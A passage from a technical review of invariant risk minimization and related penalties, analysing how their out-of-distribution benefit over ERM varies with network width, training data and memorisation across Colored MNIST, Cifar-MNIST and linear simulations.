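Lin and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training networks on Colored MNIST with ERM. They calculated an invariance penalty throughout training but did not include it in the objective. The networks had three layers with hidden widths from 64 to 1,024 units, and the training sets had 10,000 or 20,000 images.

They also measured how much each network relied on colour by swapping the colour of the digit in every test image, keeping its shape, and checking whether the predicted class changed. The share of changed predictions is zero for a network that uses only shape and 100% for one that uses only colour.

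With random initial weights, both the penalty and the reliance on colour were low. Both rose quickly as the networks learned colour. Reliance on colour then fell somewhat as they began to learn shape, and levelled off. Finally, as the networks memorised their training images, the penalty fell to zero, but 60% to 70% of test predictions still changed with the colour. The penalty disappeared sooner in wider networks and with less training data.

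That experiment used the V-REx penalty. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in a supplementary experiment with the IRMv1 penalty, which used widths from 128 to 1,024 and 5,000 or 10,000 images. At the end of training, 70% to 80% of predictions depended on colour. A low penalty on the training data is therefore poor evidence that a large network has become invariant.

These networks were trained with ERM, so the experiment doesn't show whether a penalty applied from early in training would have prevented the problem. Lin and colleagues also trained networks with IRMv1, V-REx and a third invariance method on 10,000 and 20,000 images. The penalties again fell to zero, while 20% to 40% of predictions still depended on colour. The penalties seem to have reduced the reliance on colour compared with the ERM runs.

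Exact interpolation cannot fully explain IRMv1's poor test accuracy. With its usual settings and 10,000 images, IRMv1 reached only 35.6% test accuracy, even though its training accuracy of 86.4% was far from a perfect fit.

In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, a little memorisation could be enough to remove the IRM penalty. The ERM rule follows colour, and its outputs are about 7% too small where colour is right 90% of the time and 8% too large where it is right 80% of the time. If a network makes all its outputs 7% larger, it removes the penalty in the first environment. It can then remove the penalty in the second by memorising 4.7% of that environment's images, which is almost all of the 5% where both shape and colour point to the wrong label.

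With 10,000 training images split equally between the environments, the network has to memorise only about 240 of them. Its training accuracy would rise from 85% to about 87%, and it would still classify every new image by colour. Its summed training loss would be 0.35, compared with 0.75 for the invariant rule. As both have zero penalty, the colour solution would have the lower IRMv1 objective at any penalty weight. This calculation shows that such a solution exists, but not that Lin and colleagues' networks found it.

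### Malign overfitting

Models that interpolate, meaning they fit every training example, often still predict well on new data from the same distribution, which researchers call benign overfitting. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that interpolation can nevertheless rule out invariance. The theorem covers every learning method that interpolates, not just IRM, and holds even when every label is correct.

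In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input has $d$ dimensions:

$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c + y\theta\mu_s,\ \sigma^2 I).$$

The vector $\mu_c$ is the core signal, which is the same in every environment. The spurious signal $\mu_s$ is perpendicular to $\mu_c$, and the number $\theta$, between $-1$ and 1, sets the strength and direction of $\mu_s$ in each environment. The learner has $N_1$ examples with $\theta_1 = 1$ and $N_2$ examples with another value, $\theta_2$. It is not given $\mu_c$ or $\mu_s$, whose directions are random, and $d$ is much larger than the total number of examples, $N$.

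For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the error rate in an environment is

$$Q\left(\frac{\langle w, \mu_c\rangle + \theta\langle w, \mu_s\rangle}{\sigma\|w\|}\right),$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $t$. The robust error is the highest error over all values of $\theta$. If the classifier's alignment with the spurious signal, $\langle w, \mu_s\rangle$, is at least as large as its alignment with the core signal, the numerator is zero or negative at $\theta = -1$. The robust error is then at least one half, no better than guessing.

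Wald and colleagues define interpolation as classifying every training example correctly with at least some fixed margin, relative to the size of the weights and inputs. For any positive margin up to $1/(4\sqrt{N})$, and a $\theta_2$ that is not too negative, they prove that there are signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension for which three things hold, each with probability at least 99%:

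- A simple averaging classifier interpolates the data.
- Every classifier learned from the data that interpolates with the chosen margin has a robust error of at least one half.
- A particular method that does not have to interpolate achieves a robust error as close to zero as desired.

The proof first shows that the learner can do little outside the span of its training examples, because a direction chosen without data is almost perpendicular to the unknown signals in high dimensions. One can therefore write the classifier as a weighted sum of the examples, $w = \sum_i \beta_i y_i x_i$. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the total weights $\beta_i$ in the two environments. Ignoring small noise terms,

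$$\langle w, \mu_c\rangle \approx \|\mu_c\|^2 (B_1 + B_2), \qquad \langle w, \mu_s\rangle \approx \|\mu_s\|^2(\theta_1 B_1 + \theta_2 B_2).$$

Eliminating the spurious signal requires $\theta_1 B_1 + \theta_2 B_2 = 0$. But the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular, so fitting an example with a margin roughly requires a positive weight on that example. When $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$, eliminating the signal requires $B_1 = 0$, which conflicts with fitting the first environment. When $\theta_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}$, it requires $B_1$ or $B_2$ to be negative.

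The successful method avoids this conflict by working in two stages. It splits each environment's data in half and uses one half to compute an average classifier, $w_e$, for each environment. It then uses the other half to choose just two numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and combines the classifiers as $v_1w_1 + v_2w_2$. The second stage requires the average output for positive examples to be the same in both environments. With unlimited data, this means that

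$$v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2 = 0,$$

which is exactly the condition that eliminates the spurious signal.

With $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the solution is $v_1 = -\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $v_2 = 1$. The core signals still add up to a positive total, so the classifier works on new data. But cancelling the spurious signal gives negative weights to the training examples used to compute $w_1$, so in the high-dimensional setting of the theorem, the classifier gets nearly all of them wrong.

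The core direction $\mu_c$ would be an excellent classifier and interpolates the training data with high probability, so an invariant interpolating classifier exists. Wald and colleagues show that, in their setting, no method can reliably distinguish it from other interpolating classifiers using the available data. Lin and colleagues' result concerns only the IRM objective, which does not distinguish between interpolating models.

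The theorem of Wald and colleagues shows that interpolation rules out invariance in some problems, not all. The signal strengths are chosen after the margin is fixed, and a smaller margin may require a spurious signal much stronger than the core one. The result covers every value of $\theta_2$ only if $N_2$ is at most $N_1^2\gamma^2/288$, where $\gamma$ is the margin. Even at the largest margin the theorem allows, this requires about 4,600 times as many examples in the first environment as in the second. If the two environments are equally large and $\theta_2 = -1$, equal positive weights cancel the spurious signal, so interpolation and invariance are compatible. Wald and colleagues expect the result to extend to nonlinear models but leave this to later work.

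They also ran simulations with 800 examples at $\theta_1 = 1$ and 100 at $\theta_2 = 0$. They trained linear models with ERM, IRMv1, V-REx and three other methods, increasing the number of input dimensions and repeating each setting with 15 random seeds. In low dimensions, the invariance methods had much higher robust accuracy than ERM. Once the models interpolated, beyond about 100 dimensions, this advantage shrank and IRMv1 became almost identical to ERM. The two-stage method did not interpolate and remained robust. They adjusted the noise as they added dimensions, so the problem changed along with the parameter count.

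Wald and colleagues found a similar result on Waterbirds with a different penalty. They trained linear classifiers on random features from a fixed network and penalised the difference in false-negative rates between land and water backgrounds. The penalty reduced the difference when there were too few features to interpolate the training data, but stopped working at about 1,000 features. The two-stage method reduced the difference by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

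### How much data the penalty needs

A model that cannot interpolate its training data may still have too little data for IRM, because the penalty has to be estimated from a sample. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) calculate how many examples are enough for ERM and IRM. They measure capacity by the number of predictors the learner can choose from, $|\mathcal{H}|$. Their version of IRM minimises the training loss among predictors whose estimated penalty is below a threshold $\epsilon$.

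When the average label given the full input is the same in every environment, both methods converge to the best OOD predictor. To come within $\nu$ of the lowest possible risk with probability $1 - \delta$, ERM needs at most

$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

examples, where $L$ bounds the loss. For a large model class, the bound for IRM is higher by only $(8L^2/\nu^2)\log 2$, so neither method has a clear advantage. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that many datasets of images labelled by people fall into this category, since the annotator decides on the label from the image itself.

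If the inputs include effects of the label, or features that share a hidden cause with it, ERM can stay biased even with infinite data. For linear and polynomial problems, IRM then comes within a distance of about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the best OOD predictor, given

$$\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

examples, where $L'$ bounds the slope of the loss with respect to the dummy classifier. If each parameter can take a fixed number of values, $\log|\mathcal{H}|$ is proportional to the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters therefore roughly doubles the amount of data in the bound. Halving the distance from the best predictor takes sixteen times as much data, because $\epsilon$ has to fall by a factor of four.

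This guarantee cannot cover a model that is overparameterised in the usual sense, meaning that it can fit every possible labelling of its $n$ training examples. With two classes, such a model needs at least $2^n$ predictors to choose from, so $\log|\mathcal{H}|$ is at least $0.69n$. With squared error, and with labels and outputs between $-1$ and 1, $L'$ is 4. The bound then requires more than $2{,}800n/\epsilon^2$ examples, but the learner has only $n$. This does not prove that IRM fails, because the amount of data the bound gives is sufficient but may not be necessary.

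The guarantee also requires the best OOD predictor to be among those the learner can choose, a condition that the linear model in the quadratic example violates. It also requires the number of environments to grow in proportion to $k^p$ for a polynomial of degree $p$ in $k$ inputs. For a quadratic relation in the 392 inputs of a Colored MNIST image, $k^p$ is about 154,000.

Ahuja and colleagues compared ERM and IRM on four versions of Colored MNIST, with between 1,000 and 60,000 training examples and ten runs at each size. In one version, they created the link with colour only by selecting which images to include, so the relation between image and label never changed. ERM and IRM did about equally well there. In the other three, the label influenced the colour, a hidden variable influenced both, or the two effects occurred together. IRM did better on all three, while ERM did badly whatever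 the amount of data. With a hidden common cause alone, IRM's test error was 45%, only slightly better than guessing, and ERM's was 70%.

A simulation by Lin and colleagues shows how much the amount of data matters when interpolation is impossible. They trained linear models on two invariant and two spurious inputs, then tested them on data where the spurious inputs were much noisier. The table gives the mean squared test error.

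| Training examples | ERM | IRMv1 | Model without the spurious inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 28.40 | 2.15 | 0.97 |
| 2,000 | 27.22 | 4.31 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 30.32 | 8.76 | 1.02 |
| 500 | 28.66 | 13.75 | 1.02 |

Lin and colleagues present this as evidence that IRM overfits when data are scarce. However, a linear model with four inputs cannot fit 500 noisy examples exactly, so the theorem about zero training loss does not explain the decline. Sampling error in the penalty is a more likely cause. The last column shows that 500 examples were enough to learn the invariant relation.

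### Capacity between the two limits

A model needs enough capacity to represent the invariant relation, but a model with high capacity can also memorise the training data. Suppose we add some noise to $Y$ in the quadratic example and fit a polynomial in $X$ to ten training examples from each of two environments. A polynomial of degree 1 cannot express the invariant relation, while one of degree 2 can. One of degree 19 can pass through all twenty points, including the noise, which makes the loss and the penalty zero in both environments. With 20,000 examples, a polynomial of degree 19 could no longer fit the noise exactly, and its extra capacity would do much less harm.

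The minimum capacity depends on how complex the invariant relation is, and the maximum depends on how much data there is. For Colored MNIST, a network must be able to recognise the shapes of digits but must not memorise the images whose labels contradict those shapes. If the dataset is small, there may be no suitable size, since a network that can recognise digits may also be able to memorise a few hundred images.

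Wald and colleagues show that an interpolating model can fail even when every label is correct, because it fits the random variation in individual inputs. In a problem with no noise at all, where shape identifies every cow correctly, the invariant rule has zero loss, but so does a rule that uses grass and memorises the exceptions. The penalty is also zero for both, so IRM can help only by influencing which rule training reaches first.

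## What happens to the benefit of IRM when model size is varied?

The benefit of IRM is its OOD accuracy minus that of ERM, for the same network and training data. In Arjovsky and colleagues' original Colored MNIST experiment, the benefit was 49.8 percentage points (66.9% against 17.1%). If IRM needs a network with enough capacity to learn the invariant relation but too little to memorise the exceptions, the benefit should rise and then fall as the network grows. Researchers have tested this mostly on coloured digits, either by widening a small network or by training a network of fixed width on less data.

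A large benefit does not by itself show that IRM worked. A network that guessed at random would have had a benefit of 33 points in that experiment, because ERM scored so far below 50%. An IRM network that scores well below 50% is still relying on colour, even if it scores far above ERM.

### Less data at a fixed width

Lin and colleagues kept the hidden width at 390 and trained on random subsets of Colored MNIST. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. The colour-free model is trained with ERM on images without the spurious colour, so its accuracy shows how well a network can learn shape from each subset.

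| Training images | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | Colour-free model | Benefit of IRMv1 | Benefit of V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10.80 | 67.45 | 69.12 | 72.45 | 56.7 | 58.3 |
| 40,000 | 11.03 | 65.25 | 69.10 | 71.61 | 54.2 | 58.1 |
| 30,000 | 11.08 | 63.46 | 66.94 | 70.19 | 52.4 | 55.9 |
| 20,000 | 13.58 | 58.67 | 63.35 | 69.45 | 45.1 | 49.8 |
| 15,000 | 16.22 | 49.51 | 56.50 | 68.11 | 33.3 | 40.3 |
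| 10,000 | 18.20 | 35.60 | 43.17 | 66.99 | 17.4 | 25.0 |
| 5,000 | 21.04 | 26.19 | 32.55 | 64.15 | 5.2 | 11.5 |

IRMv1's benefit fell by about 12 points when the number of training images dropped from 50,000 to 20,000, and by another 28 points when it dropped to 10,000. With 10,000 images or fewer, both methods did worse than guessing. The colour-free model lost only 8 points over the whole range, compared with 41 for IRMv1, so the difficulty of learning shapes from fewer images explains little of the decline.

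IRMv1's benefit fell by 51 points as the data shrank, and about 10 of those points came from a rise in ERM's score. ERM probably did not become more robust. A classifier that follows colour alone scores 10% at test, and flipping a random 14% of its answers would raise that to 21%. Memorising noisy labels could cause similar flips on new images.

Lin and colleagues also ran invariant rationalisation (InvRat), which fits a separate classifier to each environment and penalises the shared classifier for doing worse than them. Its benefit fell from 55.6 points to 4.4 over the same range, so the problem is not specific to the gradient penalty. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (Bae, Choi and Lee, 2021) likewise reports that IRMv1 deteriorates severely when each environment has too little data, even with more environments than spurious correlations and with the penalty close to zero.

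### Wider networks on coloured digits

In Lin and colleagues' experiments with 10,000 images, V-REx's accuracy fell from 55.2% at width 64 to 32.4% at width 1,024. ERM scored 18.2% at width 390 with the same amount of data. If ERM's accuracy was similar at the other widths, the benefit of V-REx over ERM fell from about 37 points to about 14.

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) vary model size in more detail in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*. They set out to test a method that removes connections from the network, but they also trained ordinary networks with ERM, IRMv1 and V-REx at six widths and with two amounts of data. They used Colored MNIST and Full Colored MNIST, which has ten classes and 20% label noise. In Full Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 99.9% of the time in one training environment, 70% in the other and 10% at test.

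The table gives the benefit in percentage points at each width.

| Task and training images | Method | 64 | 160 | 256 | 390 | 512 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 50,000 | IRMv1 | 44.9 | 48.3 | 44.8 | 40.8 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Colored MNIST, 50,000 | V-REx | 43.5 | 48.6 | 48.2 | 46.4 | 39.5 | 36.5 |
| Colored MNIST, 20,000 | IRMv1 | 32.1 | 36.9 | 29.3 | 21.9 | 21.0 | 12.0 |
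| Colored MNIST, 20,000 | V-REx | 28.4 | 37.0 | 38.3 | 30.7 | 27.3 | 22.6 |
| Full Colored MNIST, 50,000 | IRMv1 | 31.1 | 37.1 | 37.5 | 33.0 | 31.8 | 29.4 |
| Full Colored MNIST, 50,000 | V-REx | 20.8 | 29.3 | 32.7 | 35.2 | 36.3 | 32.9 |
| Full Colored MNIST, 20,000 | IRMv1 | 23.5 | 23.9 | 21.0 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 9.7 |
| Full Colored MNIST, 20,000 | V-REx | 17.9 | 25.5 | 25.2 | 20.1 | 13.6 | 11.8 |

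In every row, the benefit peaks at an intermediate width, usually 160 or 256. With V-REx on 50,000 images of Full Colored MNIST, it keeps rising up to 512. The widest network benefits less than the narrowest in seven of the eight rows.

Widening the network reduced the benefit of IRM more when there was less data, as one would expect if what matters is capacity relative to the number of examples. On Colored MNIST, increasing the width from 160 to 640 reduced IRMv1's benefit by about 11 points with 50,000 images and 25 points with 20,000. Almost all of the 25-point reduction came from a fall in IRMv1's accuracy, from 62.4% to 36.8%, while ERM's barely changed.

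The number of parameters does not predict where IRM's benefit begins to decline. On Colored MNIST, these networks have about 29,000 weights at width 64 and about 661,000 at width 640. Even the narrowest network has more weights than the 20,000 images, yet the benefit still grew when the width increased to 160.

IRM may help less at width 64 because small networks are harder to train, as Zhou and colleagues argue, and because the penalty adds to the difficulty. On the larger Full Colored MNIST set, V-REx's training accuracy was only 72.9% at width 64, although a rule based on shape would get 80% of the noisy labels right. Training difficulty may be a better explanation than a lack of capacity. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that IRM needs high capacity, but their quadratic example concerns a model that cannot represent the invariant relation at all, and a network of width 64 can represent the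 digits well enough. With 50,000 images of Colored MNIST, the colour-free model scored 72.6% at width 64 and 72.9% at width 160, while IRMv1 rose from 59.8% to 68.5%.

At the other end of the range, memorisation is the more likely cause. The table shows the percentage accuracy of IRMv1 on Full Colored MNIST with 50,000 images.

| Width | IRMv1, training | IRMv1, test | ERM, training |
|---|---|---|---|
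| 64 | 77.04 | 56.36 | 84.41 |
| 160 | 78.15 | 63.36 | 85.21 |
| 256 | 80.54 | 64.97 | 85.61 |
| 390 | 83.46 | 60.62 | 86.31 |
| 512 | 86.33 | 59.75 | 86.70 |
| 640 | 89.75 | 57.51 | 86.94 |

IRMv1's test accuracy stops rising at about the point where its training accuracy passes 80%, the most that a network can reach using shape alone without memorising. Following colour gets about 85% of the training labels right, and the IRMv1 network of width 640 did better than that, so it must have memorised some images. It also fitted its training data better than the ERM network of the same width, which is surprising because ERM aims only at a low training loss. One possible reason is that memorising these images also lowers the penalty, which IRMv1 multiplies by 10,000 in these experiments.

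The decline starts well before a network fits its training data perfectly. Zhou and colleagues prove that the threshold is sharp in a linear setting. Once the spurious and random features together outnumber the training examples, a predictor that uses no invariant feature can bring the whole IRM objective to zero. In their experiments, however, IRMv1's test accuracy was already falling at a training accuracy of 83%. A gradual decline is not surprising, because a network can remove the penalty by memorising only a small share of its images, as calculated earlier for the two-bit version of Colored MNIST.

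Zhou and colleagues give no measure of spread for the digit networks. If the standard deviation between runs were 9.6 points, as in Ahuja and colleagues' repetition of the original experiment, the difference between two averages of three runs would have a standard error of nearly 8 points. If it were 2.5 points, as in the original experiment, the standard error would be about 2 points. A change of a few points between neighbouring widths therefore means little, but the drop of 25 points and the similar pattern in all eight rows are harder to attribute to chance.

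Results from different studies are also hard to combine. At width 390 with 20,000 images of Colored MNIST, the benefit of IRMv1 was 45.1 points in Lin and colleagues' experiment and 21.9 in Zhou and colleagues', a difference about as large as the effect of quadrupling the width. Both teams used a penalty weight of 10,000, the same learning rate and 1,500 rounds of training. About half of the difference comes from ERM, which scored 13.6% in the first experiment and 25.4% in the second. The image format may have contributed, since Lin and colleagues used images of 32 by 32 pixels and Zhou and colleagues' networks took the original 392 inputs.

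### An 18-layer and a 50-layer network

Results for larger image networks are less consistent. *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization on Deep Models* (Lin, Lian and Zhang, 2021) compared two standard image networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which have 18 and 50 layers. ResNet-50 also uses a different building block and has a final representation four times as wide, so the two networks differ in more than depth.

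Their task, Cifar-MNIST, joins a small photograph to a handwritten digit. The photograph determines the label, except that 10% of labels are wrong, and the digit is the spurious feature. The digit agrees with the label 99.9% and 80% of the time when there are two training environments, and 99.9%, 95%, 90% and 80% of the time when there are four. At test it agrees only 10% of the time. The table gives each method's benefit in percentage points, with ERM's accuracy in the last row.

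| Method | 2 environments, 18 layers | 2 environments, 50 layers | 4 environments, 18 layers | 4 environments, 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 31.3 | 5.2 | 17.9 | 19.8 |
| V-REx | 13.0 | 13.0 | 8.8 | 5.6 |
| Risk variance penalisation | 9.9 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 18.1 |
| IRM Games | 3.5 | 6.4 | 1.5 | 8.1 |
| InvRat-EB | 38.1 | 30.4 | 32.9 | 4.8 |
| InvRat-EC | 36.3 | 43.1 | 37.7 | 45.9 |
| ERM accuracy (%) | 39.5 | 38.1 | 35.7 | 32.0 |

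Risk variance penalisation is closely related to V-REx. Ahuja and colleagues proposed IRM Games. The two versions of InvRat differ in how they parameterise the classifiers.

With two environments, IRMv1 lost most of its benefit in the larger network, where its accuracy fell from 70.8% to 43.3%. The larger network's results had a spread of 12.5 points, compared with 0.4 for the smaller one, so some of its runs may have learned a good deal of the invariant relation. With four environments, IRMv1's accuracy fell much less, from 53.6% to 51.8%, and its benefit rose only because ERM's accuracy fell by more.

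InvRat-EC is the clearest case of a larger benefit in a larger model. Its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 81.2% with two environments and from 73.4% to 77.9% with four, where perfect use of the photograph would score 90%. InvRat-EB did worse in the larger model, falling from 68.6% to 36.8% with four environments. Because two versions of one method responded to model size in opposite ways, IRMv1's results cannot show how invariance methods in general respond to it.

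The gains for risk variance penalisation are less impressive than they look, because they grew only as ERM got worse. The method's own accuracy stayed between 49.4% and 50.2% in all four settings, which is about chance if the task has two classes, as it appears to.

Adding two environments reduced IRMv1's benefit in the smaller network from 31.3 points to 17.9, which is also odd because, in theory, more environments should help. The added correlations of 90% and 95% lie between the original two, so they may have contributed little new information. If the total number of images stayed the same, each environment also had half as many, the condition in which Bae and colleagues saw IRMv1 deteriorate.

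Two later papers used the 18-layer network on a version of this task in which the weaker training correlation was 70% instead of 80%. Lin and colleagues, in their Bayesian paper, and Zhou and colleagues both report 51.3% for IRMv1, which is 11.8 points above ERM. Their averages and spreads for ERM, IRMv1 and V-REx are identical, so they are probably reporting the same runs. The ERM result of 39.5% also matches the one in Lin, Lian and Zhang's study, despite the different correlation. IRMv1's benefit in the 18-layer network was thus 31.3 points with the 80% correlation and 11.8 with the 70% correlation, a difference nearly as large as the one between 18 and 50 layers.

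### Benefits by task

Researchers have run few comparisons of model size beyond coloured digits and Cifar-MNIST. In Colored Object, the network must recognise objects cut out of photographs and pasted onto coloured backgrounds. Lin and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both used only the 18-layer network for this task, so the effect of size cannot be measured from their results. IRMv1 still kept a benefit of about 21 points in this network, which has more than ten million parameters. On Colored MNIST with 20,000 images, it kept only 12 points in a network with less than a tenth as many.

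For regression, the closest evidence is Lin and colleagues' four-input simulation, which varied the amount of data rather than model size. IRMv1 reduced mean squared test error relative to ERM by 26.3 with 5,000 examples and by 14.9 with 500. For V-REx, the reduction fell from 22.9 to 13.5.

The table gives the benefit of IRMv1 in percentage points of accuracy, except for the regression. The last row is Wald and colleagues' simulation with linear classifiers. A dash marks a sample size that the comparison does not vary.

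| Task | Source | Model size | Training examples | Label noise | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Zhou and colleagues | Width 64, 160, 640 | 50,000 | 25% | 44.9, 48.3, 37.6 |
| Colored MNIST | Zhou and colleagues | Width 64, 160, 640 | 20,000 | 25% | 32.1, 36.9, 12.0 |
| Full Colored MNIST | Zhou and colleagues | Width 64, 160, 640 | 50,000 | 20% | 31.1, 37.1, 29.4 |
| Full Colored MNIST | Zhou and colleagues | Width 64, 160, 640 | 20,000 | 20% | 23.5, 23.9, 9.7 |
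| Colored MNIST | Lin and colleagues | Width 390 | 50,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 25% | 56.7, 17.4, 5.2 |
| Cifar-MNIST, 2 environments | Lin, Lian and Zhang | 18 and 50 layers | – | 10% | 31.3, 5.2 |
| Cifar-MNIST, 4 environments | Lin, Lian and Zhang | 18 and 50 layers | – | 10% | 17.9, 19.8 |
| Colored Object | Zhou and colleagues | 18 layers | – | 5% | 20.9 |
| Colored Object | Lin and colleagues | 18 layers | – | 10% | 21.6 |
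| Linear regression | Lin and colleagues | 4 inputs | 5,000, 500 | Gaussian | Error lower by 26.3, 14.9 |
| Linear classification | Wald and colleagues | Increasing number of inputs | 900 | None | Large, then about zero |

All the image tasks in the table are artificial. In each, the researchers chose a spurious feature, made it strongly predictive of the label in training and reversed that correlation at test. This makes the benefit of IRM easy to measure, but probably larger than it would be under a milder change. Label noise also varies between tasks, but so do the images, the number of classes and the correlations, so its effect can't be isolated from the table. Separating the effects of noise and capacity would require varying both within a single task.

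There seems to be no published sweep of model size under IRM on text or tabular data, and no sweep from 2025 or 2026 that covers several kinds of task. Recent work still treats overfitting as a weakness of IRMv1. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) concludes that IRMv1 overfits by relying on spurious features, and proposes extending the penalty beyond the training environments to imitate a more diverse set of environments. Its experiments include overparameterised settings, but the paper is about the new penalty, not how the benefit of IRM changes with model size.

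### Penalty weight, training time and test data

The width sweeps used one penalty weight for every network. Lin and colleagues fixed it at 10,000 because they found that results were not sensitive to the weight above 1,000, and Zhou and colleagues used the same value. Wang and colleagues' experiments with networks of different depth suggest that the best weight may depend on network size. Tuning the weight separately at each width would be a fairer test. This might raise the scores of the widest networks, but it would not help a network that has already reached zero loss.

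The original experiment does not separate the effects of width and penalty weight either. According to *Fishr* (2021), a paper that proposes another invariance method, a single random search over 50 trials selected the width of 390 and the penalty weight of about 91,257, along with the learning rate, the weight decay and the point at which the penalty starts. Later studies adopted the width of 390, but it worked well as part of that combination, and there is no reason to think it is the best width for other settings. Kamath and colleagues drew both width and penalty weight at random in their runs on Colored MNIST, which guards against a lucky combination but does not isolate the effect of width.

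Training time is another possible confounder. Lin and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues trained their digit networks for 1,500 steps at every width, about three times as long as the 501 steps in the original experiment. Wider networks tend to fit their data in fewer steps, and Lin and colleagues saw the penalty vanish sooner in them. After 1,500 steps, a wide network has therefore had more time to memorise than a narrow one, and part of the apparent effect of width may come from training past the best point. A sweep that recorded each network's accuracy throughout training could separate the effect of width from that of overtraining.

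Lin and colleagues report accuracy at the last step, so they did not use test scores to decide when to stop. But they took most of their settings from earlier work on the same task, and Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that some of that work's results came from tuning on the test set. Any such tuning took place at or near a width of 390 and could have favoured networks of about that size, yet IRMv1's benefit in Zhou and colleagues' sweep peaked at smaller widths. For the 18-layer and 50-layer networks, Lin, Lian and Zhang's code prints test accuracy after every epoch, so the results are free of test-set selection only if they fixed the stopping point in advance. Their example command for InvRat-EC sets the penalty weight to 100 on the smaller network. If they kept each method's weight the same for both networks, IRMv1's collapse in the larger one could be partly due to tuning.

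## Can capacity be limited without using a smaller model?

A narrower network memorises less but is also harder to train. This may be why IRMv1 did worse at the smallest width than at the second-smallest in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. Several research groups have therefore kept the large network and restricted what it can fit in other ways.

### Weight decay and early stopping

Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each training step, which limits capacity as measured by weight norm. Early stopping ends training before the network has fitted all its data. Lin and colleagues tried both with IRMv1 on 10,000 Colored MNIST images.

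| Weight decay | Early stopping | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 95.21 | 21.84 |
| 0.001 | No | 86.39 | 35.60 |
| 0.001 | Yes | 84.20 | 41.92 |
| 0.01 | No | 65.29 | 49.78 |
| 0.01 | Yes | 63.61 | 50.69 |
| 0.1 | No | 50.47 | 50.44 |

With a weight decay of 0.1 the network learned nothing, so its test score of 50.44% is just guessing. With 0.01 the test score is also at chance, but training accuracy was 15.5 points higher, so the network was not just guessing. Predicting from colour alone is 85% accurate in training and 10% at test, while predicting from shape alone is 75% accurate in both. If we assume that each prediction follows colour, follows shape or is a coin toss, and ignore memorised images, the two accuracies imply that about 21% of predictions followed colour, 32% followed shape and 47% were coin tosses, so weight decay had weakened the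 network's use of both features.

This is unsurprising because weight decay acts on all weights alike. If shape needs larger weights than colour, as the simplicity argument assumes, weight decay even penalises shape more than colour.

### Limiting the number of connections

Zhou and colleagues' method, Sparse IRM, gives each weight in the representation a switch $m_i$ that is either on (1) or off (0), and limits how many switches can be on:

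$$\min_{\Phi,\, v,\, m} \; \sum_{e} R^e(v, m \odot \Phi) + \lambda\, J(v, m \odot \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad m_i \in \{0,1\}, \;\; \sum_i m_i \le K.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the weights of the representation, $v$ is the weights of the classifier, and $J$ is the penalty of IRMv1 or V-REx. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its switch. The limit $K$ applies to all layers together, so training determines how many connections each layer keeps. Gradient descent cannot adjust an on-off switch directly, so the method turns each switch on at random with some probability. It adjusts these probabilities along with the weights, keeping the sum of the probabilities at or below $K$.

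Zhou and colleagues use a linear model to explain why the limit should favour invariant features. A few invariant features determine the label, apart from noise. Each spurious feature is the label plus noise whose size depends on the environment, and many other features are random. Suppose the limit $K$ equals the number of invariant features, $d_{\text{inv}}$. A model that includes a random feature must leave out an invariant one, which raises its loss. If it includes a spurious feature, the best coefficients differ between environments, which raises its penalty. The model also cannot memorise the data, because that would take about as many features as there are examples.

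Their theorem states that the invariant features then give the lowest objective with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided each environment has more than

$$Q_1 + Q_2 \ln\frac{d}{\delta}$$

examples, where $d$ is the total number of features and $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ do not depend on it. In 2025, Du and Banerjee, in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, reported errors in the proof. In their account, it mixes up quantities measured on the sample with those of the whole population, and it omits a term that arises when the selected features cannot fully explain the label. They also find that, in this linear model, the number of examples needed depends on $d$ more strongly than through its logarithm.

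An earlier method, MRM, trains the full network before removing connections to find a subnetwork. Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues proposed it in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* (2021), building on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the conjecture that a large network contains a small subnetwork that trains just as well alone. Zhou and colleagues object that a large network may by then have memorised its data using colour and random details, with almost no weight on shape. Removing the smallest weights would then delete the connections that carry shape, and later training could not restore them. Sparse IRM avoids this by choosing connections throughout training.

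The table gives test accuracy in per cent on 20,000 Colored MNIST images. The first three columns of results are for models trained with the IRMv1 penalty.

| Width | All connections | MRM | Sparse IRM | Colour-free model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 55.6 | 60.7 | 64.7 | 66.9 |
| 160 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 65.9 | 67.3 |
| 390 | 47.3 | 65.5 | 67.9 | 70.0 |
| 640 | 36.8 | 53.6 | 68.5 | 71.6 |

MRM helped at every width in this experiment but lost 12 points between widths 390 and 640. Sparse IRM kept improving as the network grew and stayed within about three points of the colour-free model. In Full Colored MNIST, shape alone gets 80% of the training labels right. On 50,000 images of this dataset, the widest network reached a training accuracy of 90.0% with MRM and 79.2% with Sparse IRM, so Sparse IRM seems to have largely prevented memorisation.

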